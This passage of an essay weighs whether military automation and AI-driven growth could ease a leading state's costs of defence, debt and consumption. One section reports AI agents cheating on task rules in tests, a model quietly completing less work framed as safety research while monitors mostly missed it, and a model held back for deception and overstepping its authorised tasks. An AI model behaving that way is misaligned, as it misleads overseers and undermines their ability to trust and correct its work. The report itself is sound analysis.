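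The relative wealth of the two sides matters too. The United States can easily afford a ratio of 4 against Iran, whose economy is tiny next to its own. China's economy is more than 60 percent as large as America's at market exchange rates. If China spent 1 percent of its output on missiles and drones, stopping them at a ratio of 4 would cost the United States about 2.5 percent of its own output, most of its current military spending.

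### Drones and interceptors in three wars

In late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen began firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. The Secretary of the Navy told senators that by April 2024 the US Navy had nearly $1 billion of munitions to replace after its operations in the region. The Houthis apparently never hit an American warship, but most large container lines still sent their ships around Africa. The Navy had protected itself without restoring the trade route, and keeping trade routes open is part of what a hegemon pays for. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, the Navy has since begun investing in cheaper interceptors.

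The evidence from Ukraine is more favourable to the defender. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that about 90 percent of Russia's Shaheds failed to reach their targets, whereas about 90 percent of its Iskander-M ballistic missiles got through. If a Shahed costs $35,000 and one in ten reaches its target, Russia pays $350,000 for each successful strike. Russia has accepted these losses and increased its launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to over a thousand. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* nevertheless judges that Ukraine has kept the cost-exchange ratio in its favour by building up its own interceptors and radar networks, and increasingly by jamming. Ukraine also used up many expensive Western interceptors.

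But in the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides still need hundreds of thousands of troops, even though Ukraine makes four million drones a year and drones now cause most Russian casualties. One explanation, from *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), is that when two sides have similar technology and are fighting for survival, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the war. If so, automation would reduce a hegemon's need for soldiers mainly against opponents without comparable machines.

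The largest test of expensive defences began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire after 39 days of heavy fighting, but combat had resumed by July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, told Congress in May that the United States and its partners had intercepted over 6,000 drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. Scharre gives a much lower total of 1,700 drones and missiles. Cooper had better access to the data but also a reason to present the defence as a success.

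By Cooper's numbers, the drones cost Iran about $210 million, at $35,000 each. At JINSA's prices, the missiles cost between $2.9 billion and $17 billion. CBO estimates that replacing the interceptors American forces had used by August 1 would cost $13.1 billion. Over the whole campaign, American interceptors therefore cost somewhere between 0.8 and 4 times as much as Iran's drones and missiles. Including the partners' interceptors would raise this ratio, and excluding those the Americans used after the ceasefire would lower it. Drones made up about four-fifths of the weapons intercepted but less than a tenth of their cost. Cheaper drone interceptors, though useful, would therefore leave most of the cost of defence in place.

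Supply was a bigger problem than money. US officials said in August that their forces had used about 1,700 Patriot and 200 THAAD interceptors. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 Patriots a year, and about half go to allies, so replacing 1,700 would take nearly three years of its total output or nearly six years of the American share. Park estimated in July, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, that fewer than 1,000 Patriots were left. CBO expects rebuilding the interceptor stock to take at least five years, according to Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026).

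The shortage also affects Asia, where the United States would need the same interceptors. According to a Heritage Foundation report described in Defense One's *US has too few interceptors to deter war with China, experts say* (2026), it would run out of them "within days" in a war with China. The United States may already have moved parts of a THAAD battery from South Korea to the Middle East, and it reportedly told Japan that 400 Tomahawk missiles might arrive late. Missile defence is among the most automated parts of the American armed forces, and in this war it left the United States less able to meet its other commitments.

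CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* reports that the defences stopped up to 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones, but that the rest did $4 billion to $9.4 billion of damage to American bases. One missile destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million, leaving the Air Force with 15.

Still, the war was affordable for the United States. CBO puts its direct military cost at $38 billion through July, about 4 percent of a year's military spending. The daily cost fell sharply once American and Israeli aircraft controlled the sky. After a week, Iran was launching 83 percent fewer drones and 90 percent fewer missiles, and the United States could replace $2.6 million missiles with guided bombs that carried the same weight of explosive for less than $100,000 each. Only a state with a very strong air force could have done this. Air control probably saved more than better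 interceptors would have, because destroying launchers left fewer missiles and drones to intercept.

CSIS cites a Moody's estimate that the war's economic damage would cost Americans $132 billion, more than three times CBO's figure for the military cost. Oil prices rose because Iran could disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz even while it was losing the air war.

### Whether cheap weapons help the weaker side

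Scharre draws a broader conclusion in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, July/August 2026). He argues that the United States made up for smaller numbers during the Cold War with technology its rivals lacked, first nuclear weapons and later stealth and precision-guided weapons. He thinks this cannot work with drones and AI. Small drones use parts from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, and rivals match American AI models within months.

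When militaries have similar technology, those that adopt it sooner and use it better gain an advantage. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation. This is consistent with Horowitz's finding that organisation can matter as much as money.

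By this standard the United States has done poorly. Ukraine has less than a hundredth of America's economic output but makes four million drones a year, while the US Army buys 50,000. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, begun in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The armed services also tend to use drones in ways that preserve existing jobs. The Navy turned a planned carrier-based combat drone into a tanker that refuels piloted fighters. The Army sent its drone operators to Iraq and Afghanistan in rotation, so about two-thirds were at home and not flying, whereas the Air Force flew its drones from US bases and could use its operators continuously.

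Scharre's evidence shows that cheap weapons help weaker states do damage, but not that they help them win. Iran could not protect its own airspace, and CSIS found little sign that Iranian attacks restricted American operations. However, a hegemon has more to protect than its challengers do. It has to keep a strait safe enough for insurers and shipping companies, while Iran only has to make it dangerous. Cheap drones can therefore raise a hegemon's protection costs considerably without bringing any challenger close to replacing it.

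The opposing view is that a single drone matters much less than the system around it. In Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argues for studying the whole architecture that lets a military see, decide, strike and update faster than its enemy. Schmidt has an interest in this view because he backs the venture that makes Merops, but the war with Iran provides some support for it. American forces used language models to help choose targets and plan strikes, drawing on intelligence from many sources, and hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days. Such a system needs satellites, secure networks and data centres, which Iran could not have bought for the price of a few thousand Shaheds.

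Rich states can copy cheap weapons too. The United States based its LUCAS drone on the Shahed, but matching the Shahed's cost and production numbers was harder than copying its design. CSIS puts the price of LUCAS at $35,000, the same as Scharre's higher figure for the Shahed. But LUCAS carries a 40-pound warhead about 500 miles, which is less than half the Shahed's payload and less than half its range. American forces also had too few of them to match Iran's salvos.

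Large, expensive drones have also become less useful. Small Wars Journal's *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (2026) argues that they were effective in the first two decades of the century because their targets had little or no air defence. In Ukraine, Yemen and Iran they faced opponents who could shoot them down. Most of the aircraft the United States lost in the Iran war were drones, though partly because commanders would rather risk a drone than a crew.

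The argument from scale favours the United States against Iran or the Houthis, but it may not against China, which has the world's largest drone industry. Even drones that the Pentagon buys from American firms often contain Chinese parts. The United States has more computing power, which Scharre compares to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, and he therefore wants tighter controls on chips. China also keeps buying large numbers of piloted aircraft and big warships, so its planners evidently don't expect drones alone to decide a war in the Pacific.

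### What the United States is building

The Pentagon plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 small drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. The Army separately wants at least a million by 2028. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, with a target start date of October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo of November 30. A separate command could protect drones from services that would rather keep their pilots. But it could repeat Britain's mistake with naval aviation if it separates the drones from the forces they must fight alongside.

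Much larger sums are going into interceptors and other munitions. Park reports that the administration asked for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a war funding request. Lockheed Martin intends to raise its yearly output of Patriots to 2,000 by 2030 and has agreed to expand its capacity for THAAD interceptors from 96 a year to 400. More production should lower the cost of each interceptor somewhat, but total spending will rise for years first.

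The most ambitious programme is Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States. According to the Associated Press' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), President Trump first put its price at $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system with the capabilities he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including pay for the extra staff needed to run it. That is about $60 billion a year, equal to about 6 percent of American military spending in 2025.

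Most of the money would go to space-based interceptors. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that CBO's design includes 7,800 of them, costing $743 billion in total, or about $95 million for each place in orbit over the 20 years. They cost so much partly because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment, and the defender has to buy many more satellites to stop one more missile.

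According to Defense One, the system would cost $448 billion without the space-based interceptors, and the head of the programme, General Michael Guetlein, has said that the interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that CBO concluded Russia or China could overwhelm the system even with the interceptors. It might still be worth having against a country with only a few missiles, but the United States would also have to keep paying for nuclear deterrence against a major rival.

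### A saving or a change in trend

In the earlier example of a leader and a faster-growing challenger, the leader starts by spending 3 percent of its output on its military. If automation eventually halved what the leader pays for a given amount of military strength, this burden would fall to 1.5 percent. But because the challenger's economy keeps growing faster, the burden would return to 3 percent after about 24 years.

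| Whose unit costs halve | Leader's burden at once | Leader's burden after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| The leader's only | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Both sides' | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| The challenger's only | 6.0% | 10.7% |

If the cost of military strength halves for both sides and the challenger keeps spending the same share of its output, the challenger gets twice as much strength. The leader then needs twice as much strength at half the price, so its burden does not change. If the challenger instead halved its military budget, both countries would save money, but a challenger that wanted to overtake the leader would have little reason to make that cut.

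If cheap drones halve only the challenger's costs, the leader's burden doubles. Scharre's argument points to this outcome if the United States fails to adapt. Halving only the leader's costs is optimistic by comparison. Replacing half the troops with free machines would save 10 to 12 percent, which would delay the rise in the burden by only about four years.

To stop the burden from rising, the leader's unit costs would have to fall almost 3 percent a year faster than the challenger's for as long as the challenger's economy grew faster. If the challenger matched the leader's steady progress in AI a little later, that progress would delay the rise but not prevent it. Suppose automation cuts the leader's costs by 20 percent a year and the challenger follows eight months behind. The leader's costs then stay about 14 percent below the challenger's. Because this gap never widens, it is equivalent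 to a one-time saving of 14 percent and delays the rise by about five years. If costs halved every year, the same eight-month lead would delay it by about 16 years.

### Whether the machines do what they are told

All of these savings depend on automated forces doing what the state orders. Soldiers sometimes disobey or panic, but usually in small numbers and for different reasons. Copies of one AI model share its faults, so thousands of machines could make the same mistake at once. The machines may also be hardest to correct when they are most useful. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, who can then no longer call them back.

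In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents break the rules of a task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Even at 0.8 percent, a military that gave agents 10,000 tasks a day would have to deal with about 80 violations. The tests did not involve weapons, and models may cheat less in routine work than in scenarios that tempt them, but an enemy would actively try to make them fail.

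A model may also do a job badly without disclosing it. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items when the work was described as safety research, but about 16 percent when similar work was described as capabilities research. The lower rate was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a model had similar doubts about a military order, commanders might not find out until the operation failed, which would be much harder to plan around than an open refusal.

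Governments also depend on the companies that build the models. According to Scharre, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's technology to be available for "any lawful use", while the company wanted limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Scharre thinks this made engineers at other companies less willing to work with the military, so an attempt to gain more control may have reduced the state's access to the best models.

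People can supervise the machines, but this reduces the savings and slows the machines down. Developers can also withhold a model until it behaves better. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay did it little harm. A military that held back an unreliable system while its rival deployed one might lose a war, so it would be under more pressure to take the risk.

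## Rising consumption, falling investment and what AI productivity would change

Even if automation made defence cheap and reliable, a leading state would still have to divide the rest of its income between consumption and investment. Gilpin expected consumption to take a growing share, because it is politically hard to give people less than they have come to expect. Cutting investment is easier at first than holding down consumption, which risks class conflict, or neglecting the armed forces, which risks defeat. But it eventually leaves less for both consumption and defence.

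### Why growth slows while demands rise

Gilpin, following the economist Harvey Leibenstein, describes an economy's growth as an S-shaped curve. At first the economy uses primitive techniques, invests little and hardly grows. It then grows very fast as it adopts better techniques, usually from more advanced countries. Once the economy is mainly urban and industrial, growth slows because it now depends on new inventions. Simon Kuznets had described a similar pattern for single innovations, each of which eventually stops adding to growth. If an innovation raises output by 20 percent but takes 40 years to spread, it adds just under half a percentage point a year to growth over that time. The economy then keeps the extra output but returns to its old growth rate.

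The curve explains well why followers grow faster than leaders, but it is less clear that the leader's own growth has to fade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research by the economist Charles Jones showing that American output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years. The gains from electricity, cars and computers each tailed off, but other innovations took their place. This record is evidence against a fixed limit to growth, and also against the hope that AI will raise the growth rate permanently, since none of those technologies did.

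Meanwhile, Gilpin expects consumption to rise faster than output. Ordinary people begin to demand what only the elite used to enjoy, and governments provide more welfare, from bread and circuses in Rome to pensions and medical care today. Economists call the public part of this tendency Wagner's law, after Adolph Wagner, a nineteenth-century German economist. If public spending rises by e percent whenever income rises by 1 percent, its share of income changes like this:

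new share = old share × (new income ÷ old income)^(e − 1)

If e is 1.2, a state that spends 20 percent of national income will spend 23 percent once income has doubled, and faster growth only means it reaches that share sooner. Growth reduces the share only if e is below 1.

Gilpin noted that research in his day tended to support Wagner, though the rise in public spending's share of output might be cyclical. Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht later found that this share grew in rich countries from about a tenth around 1870 to about two-fifths by 1980, and much more slowly after that. Dynan and colleagues report that most kinds of US federal spending have shown no trend relative to output for decades. Pensions and health care are the exceptions, so Wagner's law now applies in the United States mostly to spending on old age and medicine. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the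 major health programmes at 6.0 percent of output this year, compared with an average of 3.5 percent over the past 50 years.

As an economy matures, workers also move from farming into manufacturing and then into services, where productivity tends to grow more slowly. William Baumol explained why this makes services expensive. A nurse looks after about as many patients as before, but hospitals must raise her pay to keep her from leaving for a more productive industry. The shift to services also slows productivity growth across the economy. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year in manufacturing and 0.5 percent in services, it grows by 1.75 percent overall when each employs half the workforce, but by 1 percent when services employ 80 percent.

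Gilpin thought the Soviet bloc might have an advantage over the West because its governments could suppress consumption and put more into arms and military industry. The Soviet economy stagnated anyway. Protecting investment's share of income does little good if the investment is wasteful.

### The Dutch Republic and interwar Britain

Gilpin's main example of the squeeze is the Dutch Republic. In the mid-seventeenth century it led Europe in finance and industry. Its goods outsold all others, its ships were technically better, and Amsterdam was the main capital market. Then the republic's enemies multiplied, and the land taxes that paid for its defence made its exports less competitive. The Dutch lost the high profits that had provided their surplus, and a more efficient Britain overtook them, though Gilpin does not say that they became poor.

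Dutch interest rates fit the last step of his theory poorly. If defence and consumption had left too little for investment, borrowing should have become expensive. But Ferguson (2025) reports in *Ferguson's Law* that the market rate on Dutch bonds fell to 2.5 percent in 1747, even though the public debt grew from 50 million guilders in 1632 to 250 million in 1752. The Dutch had plenty of savings, but investors had come to prefer the safe income from bonds to riskier ventures. They also bought British government bonds, which helped pay for their rival's wars. The Dutch case is good evidence that protection costs can damage an economy's competitiveness, but not that they leave it short of capital.

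Gilpin claims that affluence corrupts, and investors' preference for safe bonds over risky ventures might seem to confirm this. He borrows the historian Carlo Cipolla's comparison with families, in which one generation makes a fortune, the next keeps it and the third wastes it. He also thinks that a dominant people comes to see its privileges as natural, so it won't make concessions to challengers or accept sacrifices to stop them. He cites E. H. Carr's charge that the British failed to meet democratic Germany's fair demands and then were unwilling to fight Hitler.

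Gilpin is right to be wary of such explanations, because the British case also has a financial one. According to Ferguson, interest on First World War debt took more than two-fifths of British public spending in the late 1920s. The Treasury feared that rearming would damage a fragile recovery and leave the country less able to pay for a long war. Students at the Oxford Union voted in 1933 not to fight for king and country, but their generation did fight six years later.

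### When interest costs more than defence

Ferguson extends this argument about debt into a general rule, proposing that a great power risks losing its status if it spends more on servicing its debt than on defence. He names the rule after Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who warned against public borrowing. Missing interest payments frightens lenders and makes the next loan more expensive, while cutting pensions or services loses the government support at home. Defence is usually the easiest budget to cut, but rivals notice when the armed forces shrink.

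| State | When debt service exceeded military spending | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1575–83 | Spain stayed powerful for decades, but debt later consumed most of Castile's revenue |
| Britain | Most of the eighteenth century, by one estimate | Britain lost its American colonies but became the leading power |
| France | The 1780s | The crown suspended payments in 1788, and revolution came in 1789 |
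| Ottoman Empire | Several years in the 1870s | It defaulted in 1875, and its creditors took over important taxes |
| Austria-Hungary | Most years from 1867 to 1912 | It had a weak army and collapsed in 1918 |
| Britain | 1920–36 | Britain failed to deter Hitler but was on the winning side in 1945 |

Ferguson calls his threshold, the point at which debt service exceeds defence spending, a useful indicator and accepts that a state can recover after crossing it. His own cases suggest that it is not a very good one. In 1739 Britain spent 42 percent of its budget on debt service and 39 percent on its army and navy, and went on to defeat France in the Seven Years' War. For most of the period from 1818 to 1854, when Britain led the world, debt service took more than half of central government spending. In 1913 all the great powers spent more on defence than on debt service, just before a war that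 destroyed four empires. American interest payments also exceeded defence spending from 1790 to 1809, in the 1920s and briefly in 1998. The United States was rising in the first two periods and had no serious rival in the third.

These exceptions arise partly because a state can cross the limit by cutting its forces when it feels safe, rather than by losing control of its debt. Ferguson also chose states that carried heavy debts for a long time, which makes it hard to tell how many others did so without declining. Britain had an advantage over France because it could borrow at an interest rate about 2.4 percentage points lower, so the same interest payments supported a much larger debt and a larger navy.

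Unlike the other burdens in Gilpin's theory, interest payments also do not use up output themselves. When a government pays interest to its own citizens, money moves from taxpayers to bondholders, who may invest it. The damage comes from the taxes, the payments to foreigners, and whatever the government cuts to pay the interest.

By CBO's figures, the United States crossed the limit in 2024, when net interest reached 3.1 percent of output and defence 3.0 percent. From the Cuban missile crisis to the fall of the Berlin Wall, interest had averaged 1.8 percent and defence 6.4 percent. The exact date of the crossing depends on how defence is defined, since estimates of American military spending in 2023 range from 2.8 to 3.4 percent of output. Interest has since remained higher than defence spending. Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* that net interest rose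 8 percent to $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026, a record 3.2 percent of output and nearly a fifth of federal revenue.

The United States could satisfy Ferguson's law again by borrowing to increase military spending, but its finances would deteriorate. The $1.5 trillion military budget that President Trump wants for 2027 would far exceed the interest bill, even if it were funded with debt. A better test is whether the country's debt is growing faster than its income.

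### What faster growth does to debt

Ferguson concludes that, without big cuts to pensions and health programmes, only a "productivity miracle" can bring the United States back within the limit. The effect of such a miracle follows from a simple equation:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) + d

The debt ratio is government debt as a share of yearly output, r is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of output. Both rates include inflation. The primary deficit, d, is the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of output. When r is above g, the debt ratio rises even if taxes cover all spending except interest.

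CBO puts federal debt held by the public at 101 percent of output in 2026 and the primary deficit at 2.6 percent. If the interest rate is 4 percent and output also grows by 4 percent a year, including 2 percent inflation, interest raises the debt ratio as much as growth lowers it. The ratio then rises by the primary deficit, 2.6 points a year. The table shows what happens if AI adds one point to growth.

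| Case | Interest rate | Growth | Primary deficit | Debt after 10 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra growth | 4% | 4% | 2.6% | 127% | 179% |
| One point more growth | 4% | 5% | 2.6% | 117% | 144% |
| Interest rates rise as well | 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 127% | 179% |
| Rates rise, but the primary deficit halves | 5% | 5% | 1.3% | 114% | 140% |

The first row is a simplification, but it ends close to CBO's projection of 175 percent in 2056. With an extra point of growth and unchanged interest rates, debt is 35 points lower after 30 years, though still rising. If interest rates also rise by a point, the benefit disappears. In practice a little would remain, because the government pays the higher rate only as it replaces old debt. If that took five years, debt would end about 3 points lower than in the third row.

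Interest rates would probably rise. People who expect to be richer want to spend more now, and companies want to borrow to invest in the new technology. CBO (2026) expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of higher debt and partly because of faster productivity growth. An inflow of foreign savings could hold rates down, while heavy spending on data centres and power stations could push them up further.

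Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States would grow out of its debt with 3 percent growth. CBO expects growth to average 1.8 percent over the next decade. Even with 3 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, debt reaches 144 percent of output, as the second row of the table shows. Growth of 3 percent would be enough only if the primary deficit also fell substantially.

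The equation also explains why the debt ratio has barely moved this year despite a deficit of almost $2 trillion. The average interest rate on the debt was 3.53 percent, while output grew by about 6 percent in money terms, two-thirds of which was inflation. This is unlikely to last. Ma reports that the ten-year Treasury yield is above 5 percent, compared with CBO's forecast of 4.1 percent, and that about a third of the publicly held debt falls due within a year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that rates one point above forecast would add $3.5 trillion to the debt (Pringle 2026, *When interest on national debt overtook military spending*).

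Britain twice eased the burden of heavier debts without exceptional productivity growth. In the 1930s the Depression lowered interest rates. After 1947, when debt exceeded 250 percent of output, governments held rates down with financial controls and let inflation erode the debt, which led to repeated currency crises. The United States would find it harder to erode its debt this way. American debt has an average maturity of about six years, so lenders can soon demand higher rates if they expect inflation, whereas more than two-fifths of Britain's interwar debt never had to be repaid or refinanced.

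### What AI has added so far

American productivity figures do not yet show unusually fast growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

Investment in AI is much easier to see. According to Fortune, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. This equals more than 2 percent of American output, though not all of it is for AI and some goes abroad. Gilpin expected an ageing hegemon to invest too little, and this boom is a strong counterexample. But building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later uses it productively.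 The investment also competes with government borrowing for savings, which tends to raise r in the debt equation before it raises g.

Only a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing. Gallup found that 53 percent of employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

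Firms that use AI heavily can produce much more of some things. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not keep up with the releases.

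Coding is only part of making software, and the rest of the work limits the gain. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, total output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

A rise of 180 percent means coding is 2.8 times as fast. If coding takes 36 percent of the work, releases rise by 30 percent, about as much as the researchers found. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56 percent. I assumed the 36 percent to fit the result, but the same limit applies in any job where AI speeds up some steps and people still do the others.

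### Forecasts and the importance of adoption

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, a gain of less than 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take on in that time, 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving, about 14 percent. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade after wide adoption. Much higher forecasts assume that AI will also take over research, so that each advance speeds up the next.

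Acemoglu wrote before AI agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so his estimate of the share of tasks AI would take on is probably too low. If AI took on tasks worth 30 percent of output and made them 30 percent cheaper, the same method would give a gain of 9 percent, or nearly 0.9 points a year for ten years. The method does not cover the following decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI's contribution to growth would peak in the early 2030s and then fade, as Kuznets would have expected.

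The official American forecast is close to the low end. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade to total factor productivity growth, which is the growth in output that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. By 2036, that would make the business sector only about 1 percent more productive than it would be without AI.

How quickly firms and public services adopt AI may matter more than who builds the best model. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power as they spread through the whole economy over decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread new machine tools and methods through more of its industries. In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and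 some kinds of chips, while the United States used computers better across the rest of its economy. Ding thinks the winners had a broader supply of ordinary engineers, not necessarily the best scientists.

On this view, a lead of several months in frontier models matters little if the leader's firms are slow to use them. Suppose the leader's AI raises productivity by 10 percent in the firms that adopt it, and a rival's AI raises it by 9 percent. If a quarter of the leader's economy adopts AI and 40 percent of the rival's does, overall productivity rises by 2.5 percent in the leader's economy and 3.6 percent in the rival's. China's cheap open-weight models could help it achieve wider adoption, although American firms can use them too.

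Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI could differ from them. Companies can start using a new model over the internet on the day of its release, without waiting for factories or wiring. AI agents may also do some of the engineering that adoption requires, which would make a large supply of trained people less important. But so far, the gap between what the models can do and how many firms use them supports Ding's theory. Some of the delay may come from groups that try to block adoption because they would lose from it.

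### Whether growth would end the squeeze

Dynan and colleagues estimate how American debt would change if AI added 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the business sector, beyond what CBO already assumes. After 30 years, output would be about 16 percent higher, and debt would be 39 percentage points lower than the 175 percent of output that CBO projects. This reduction would offset about half of the projected rise in debt.

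Of those 39 points, 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the projection, a retiree's Social Security pension rises only with prices, and discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, falls from 6.1 percent of output in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Higher tax revenue as a share of output contributes only 2 points. The remaining 7 are the net effect of higher output and higher interest rates on existing debt. The improvement therefore depends on voters and politicians accepting a smaller government relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues point out that voters and politicians have generally not accepted this. Americans' median real income has risen by more than half in 50 years, yet there is still little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits.

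Defence is about half of discretionary spending. If it kept that share, it would fall to a little over 2 percent of output by 2056. Keeping defence spending at its present ratio to China's military budget could take more than twice that percentage of output after ten years, if China's budget keeps growing as fast as it did in 2025. The projected relief from debt thus depends partly on the assumption that protection costs will fall.

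In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) look at a larger and faster gain and find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 percent of output to 2 percent. Bove (2026) puts the saving at up to $2.2 trillion in 2036. But more than half of it could disappear if AI also put people out of work, moved income to capital, raised interest rates, started an arms race, and helped people live longer and so draw pensions for more years. CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, so losing half the saving would leave a deficit of about $2 trillion.

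Ageing would put pressure on the budget even without these side effects. According to AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, the gap between spending on Social Security and Medicare and the payroll taxes and premiums that fund them will grow from 2.7 percent of output in 2026 to an average of 5.2 percent in 2047–56. Economic growth reduces the cost of existing retirees' pensions relative to output, but new pensions rise with wages. Growth helps even less with health care, because the cost per patient has usually risen faster than income.

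AI may also shrink the tax base. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax less than a tenth. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is not the only possible cause, but it could take the decline much further. The estimates by Dynan and colleagues show how much the distribution of the gains matters:

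| Who receives the extra income | Extra productivity growth per year | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 0.5 points | 39 points lower |
| The richest fifth, from work and capital | 0.5 points | 49 points lower |
| The richest fifth, from work and capital | 1 point | 94 points lower |
| The richest fifth, from capital only | 1 point | 49 points lower |

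Inequality by itself helps the budget, because the rich pay higher tax rates. But when all the gains go to capital, doubling productivity growth doesn't reduce debt any further. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect 15 percent of the extra capital income, compared with about 26 percent of the richest fifth's total income. For the last two rows, they also assume that many people permanently lose their jobs, but their estimates exclude any new programmes to support those people.

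Services that are hard to automate could slow growth again even if AI transformed everything else. As an invented example, suppose that productivity grows by 10 percent a year in the half of all work that is easy to automate, and by 0.5 percent in the other half, such as nursing and child care. Suppose too that people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions. Total output at first grows by 5 percent a year. As automated work gets cheaper, the services that are hard to automate take up a larger share of the workforce and of spending, so growth falls to about 3 percent after ten years, 1.7 percent after 20 and 1 percent after 30, even though AI keeps improving at the same pace. The slowdown would be milder if people replaced some personal services with automated ones.

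In this scenario, AI reverses Gilpin's squeeze for a couple of decades but does not remove its cause. Governments would be among the first affected when the squeeze returned, because they buy so many services that are hard to automate, including care, teaching and policing. The cost of these services would rise with wages elsewhere, even if demand for them did not grow.

AI could remove this cause of decline only if it also did the nursing and teaching, to a standard that people accepted. Growth would then no longer depend on the services where productivity rises most slowly, but far more of the income would go to the owners of machines. A government that taxed them enough could pay for pensions, care and defence together, but the owners would have strong reasons to oppose such a tax and plenty of money to spend opposing it.

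## Organised interests and institutional sclerosis in an economy with AI

The owners of AI companies would have another advantage in opposing such a tax, because there are so few of them. Mancur Olson built his theory of national decline on the observation that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

### Why small groups organise first

Suppose two firms dominate an industry and would gain equally from a tax loophole. Each would get half of whatever its own lobbying achieved, so it might lobby even if the other did nothing. If a million people would share the gain, each would get a millionth of it but bear the whole cost of their own lobbying, so it makes sense to leave the work to others. Olson (2008) points out in *collective action* that no major country has an organisation to which most of its consumers belong, and that the unemployed have not organised anywhere.

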